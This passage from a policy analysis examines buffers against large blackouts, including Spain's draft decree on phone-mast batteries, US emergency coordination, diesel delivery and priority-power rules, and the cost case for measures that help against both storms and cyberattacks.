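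The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended research on such islands in 2017, but the Energy Department never acted on it. Stockton accepts that the plan may not be feasible. Modelling the boundaries and rehearsing the early stages would cost little compared with building anything. It would be premature to rely on splitting the grid in response to a warning while nobody can say how often that would be a mistake.

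### The first hours: keeping phones alive

Governments can extend mobile coverage by regulation more easily than any other buffer, and Spain has come close to doing so. In June 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced a decree that would require operators to provide four hours of mobile coverage in a power cut. This would apply to 50% of the population in the first year after the decree took effect, 65% in the second and 75% in the third. Facilities whose failure could affect several regions would need 12 hours of backup power, and the central control sites of a national network would need 24. Companies that connect the 112 emergency centres would have to draw up security plans and provide alternative routes for calls.

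The government first planned to cover 85% of the population but lowered the target after consulting operators and the regulator, according to Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage*.

The regulator supported the aim but had several objections to the draft, which CNMC (2026) published in March:

- The draft risked duplicating two European laws, one on cybersecurity and one on the resilience of critical organisations. Companies might have had to write the same security plan twice.
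- It questioned the size at which the duties would start to apply to a company, and which duties should apply to some kinds of digital infrastructure.
- It wanted the battery requirement phased in, with cheaper options first in some areas, such as letting customers roam onto rival networks. Satellite backup could follow later.
- It asked the government to consider better backup power in rural areas.

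The ministry's June version has the phasing.

Spain has not adopted the decree. In late October, El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026) reported that the EU had cleared the text and that cabinet approval was close. Under the decree, phone operators could share the cost with mast owners. But Revista Ejecutivos, in *Las telecos se libran por ahora de instalar baterías en las torres*, doesn't expect approval from the caretaker government in office since the general election. Even if the next government adopts the decree in 2027, the 75% requirement won't apply until around 2030. Without waiting for the decree, Telefónica and the mast company Cellnex have extended an agreement on backup power to 3,800 sites, according to El Español.

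Four hours of battery backup at phone masts would have helped on the afternoon of 28 April 2025, when people were trying to reach relatives and get help with medical equipment. But the batteries would have run out before loss of signal peaked, about nine hours after the collapse, when grid crews also needed their phones. Covering that peak would take a 12-hour rule and about three times as much battery. A mast that draws 3 kilowatts would need 36 kilowatt-hours instead of 12, and many city rooftops have no room for that.

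The 75% threshold also leaves about 12 million people without a guarantee. Operators will probably meet it in towns, where one mast serves more customers. Rural coverage would then depend on whatever batteries are already there. Crews drive furthest to reach rural substations, so weak rural coverage could slow the return of power.

Roaming looks like the best value of the regulator's suggestions. At the worst point in Portugal, about 16% of MEO's customers had no signal, compared with over 90% of DIGI's. If DIGI's customers had been able to use MEO's masts, most of them could probably have connected. They would also have added to the congestion, so an operator might have to limit roaming phones to calls and texts. Emergency calls can already use any network.

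Roaming can't help once every mast in an area has stopped working. For that stage, CNMC recommends wider use of digital radio and automatic public alerts. Phone alerts also need working masts, so authorities should send the important ones in the first hours. After that, radio can still reach anyone with a battery-powered receiver.

### Who gives the orders?

Governments also have to organise their response before the phones fail. In the United States, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would be the national coordinator in a major cyberattack. But in a CSIS analysis, Andrew Faulhaber points out that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies. The agencies would meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum. Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local officials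 would work together.

Meeting in person makes sense if phone masts last two to eight hours after the power fails. Officials would need to know where to go without waiting for a call, and the building would need its own generator and links to the grid operators.

Private companies own most American infrastructure, and with a few exceptions they have no duty to cooperate with the government in a cyberattack. The biggest exception is electricity. In a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can issue orders to the companies that run the high-voltage grid and its power stations, without notice if necessary. That authority is much clearer than CISA's. But the Federal Power Act's definition of the bulk grid excludes local distribution, and local companies reconnect individual hospitals and pumping stations. The federal government could probably get power to the edge of a city faster than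 it could get diesel to the city's waterworks.

Officials and industry began discussing emergency orders after Congress authorized them in December 2015. According to Stockton, they have made little progress on draft orders that companies could rehearse, and have discussed only restoring power, not protecting the grid before an attack. He suggests public exercises in which operators simulate the early stages and then briefly open a few selected lines.

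Europe has gaps too. Spain still has to appoint a permanent authority for the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows, and CNMC is doing the job provisionally.

### The following days: fuel and priority power

Once the phone masts fail, most of what still works runs on diesel. Refuelling contracts cost little, but suppliers may have promised the same tankers to many sites. Stockton found no data on whether American delivery fleets could serve all their customers at once, and doubts that many could. Governments could check cheaply by asking suppliers how many emergency contracts and tankers they have.

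Bigger tanks reduce the number of deliveries each generator needs. In the earlier invented region, 240 deliveries a day could keep only 200 of 1,000 generators running. If every site doubled its 20-hour tank, the same number of deliveries would support 400, provided the tankers could carry the extra fuel. If every site also cut its fuel consumption by a third, they would support 600. Somebody would still have to decide which 400 generators stop, and a supplier working through its contracts may not put hospitals first. Environmental rules in some places also limit how much diesel a site can store.

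Priority power exempts sites such as waterworks and gas facilities from deliberate cuts. It can reduce the need for diesel when the grid is short of electricity but still running, as in Texas in 2021. Registering a site costs almost nothing, but each exemption means longer cuts for other customers.

Suppose a grid must cut 20% of its demand, reserves another 25% for automatic load shedding, and protects a further 25% from cuts. The cuts then rotate among the remaining half, and each customer in that half is off for 9.6 hours a day. If officials raise the protected share to 35%, the others are off for 12 hours a day. If officials protect everyone with a good case, too few customers are eventually left to rotate the cuts among, which is close to what happened in Texas.

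Operators usually cut power to whole circuits, so keeping one pump running also keeps power on for the houses and shops on its circuit. If an important pump has its own line or a generator, operators can include the rest of the circuit in rotating outages. Utilities also have to check that the sites on their priority lists keep power, since some listed sites in Texas reportedly lost it anyway.

### Measures that also help against storms

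Mast batteries, generators, fuel deliveries, priority lists, correct relay settings and tested black-start plants help whatever caused the blackout. Searching for intruders and segmenting networks help only against people who break into computer systems, though these include criminals as well as states.

This affects what companies will pay for. Stockton notes that NERC, which sets American grid standards, has found it hard to justify the cost of hardening against rare disasters. Suppose bigger mast batteries would prevent $200 million of harm in a half-day blackout, and that storms and faults cause one such blackout every 20 years. The batteries are then worth $10 million a year without counting attacks. If attacks cause one more such blackout every 50 years, the batteries are worth $14 million a year. A measure that prevents the same harm only in attacks is worth $4 million a year, so the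 case for it depends much more on how likely attacks are.

Preparing for storms is not enough on its own, because utilities get more notice of a storm than of an attack. Forecasts let them call in staff and fill tanks days before a hurricane, while an attacker can choose a cold night when generators are already struggling. The early stages of Stockton's plan are meant to give utilities similar notice in an international crisis. Returning lines from maintenance, starting up slow-starting power stations and topping up diesel tanks would cost some money if no attack came, but nobody would lose power.
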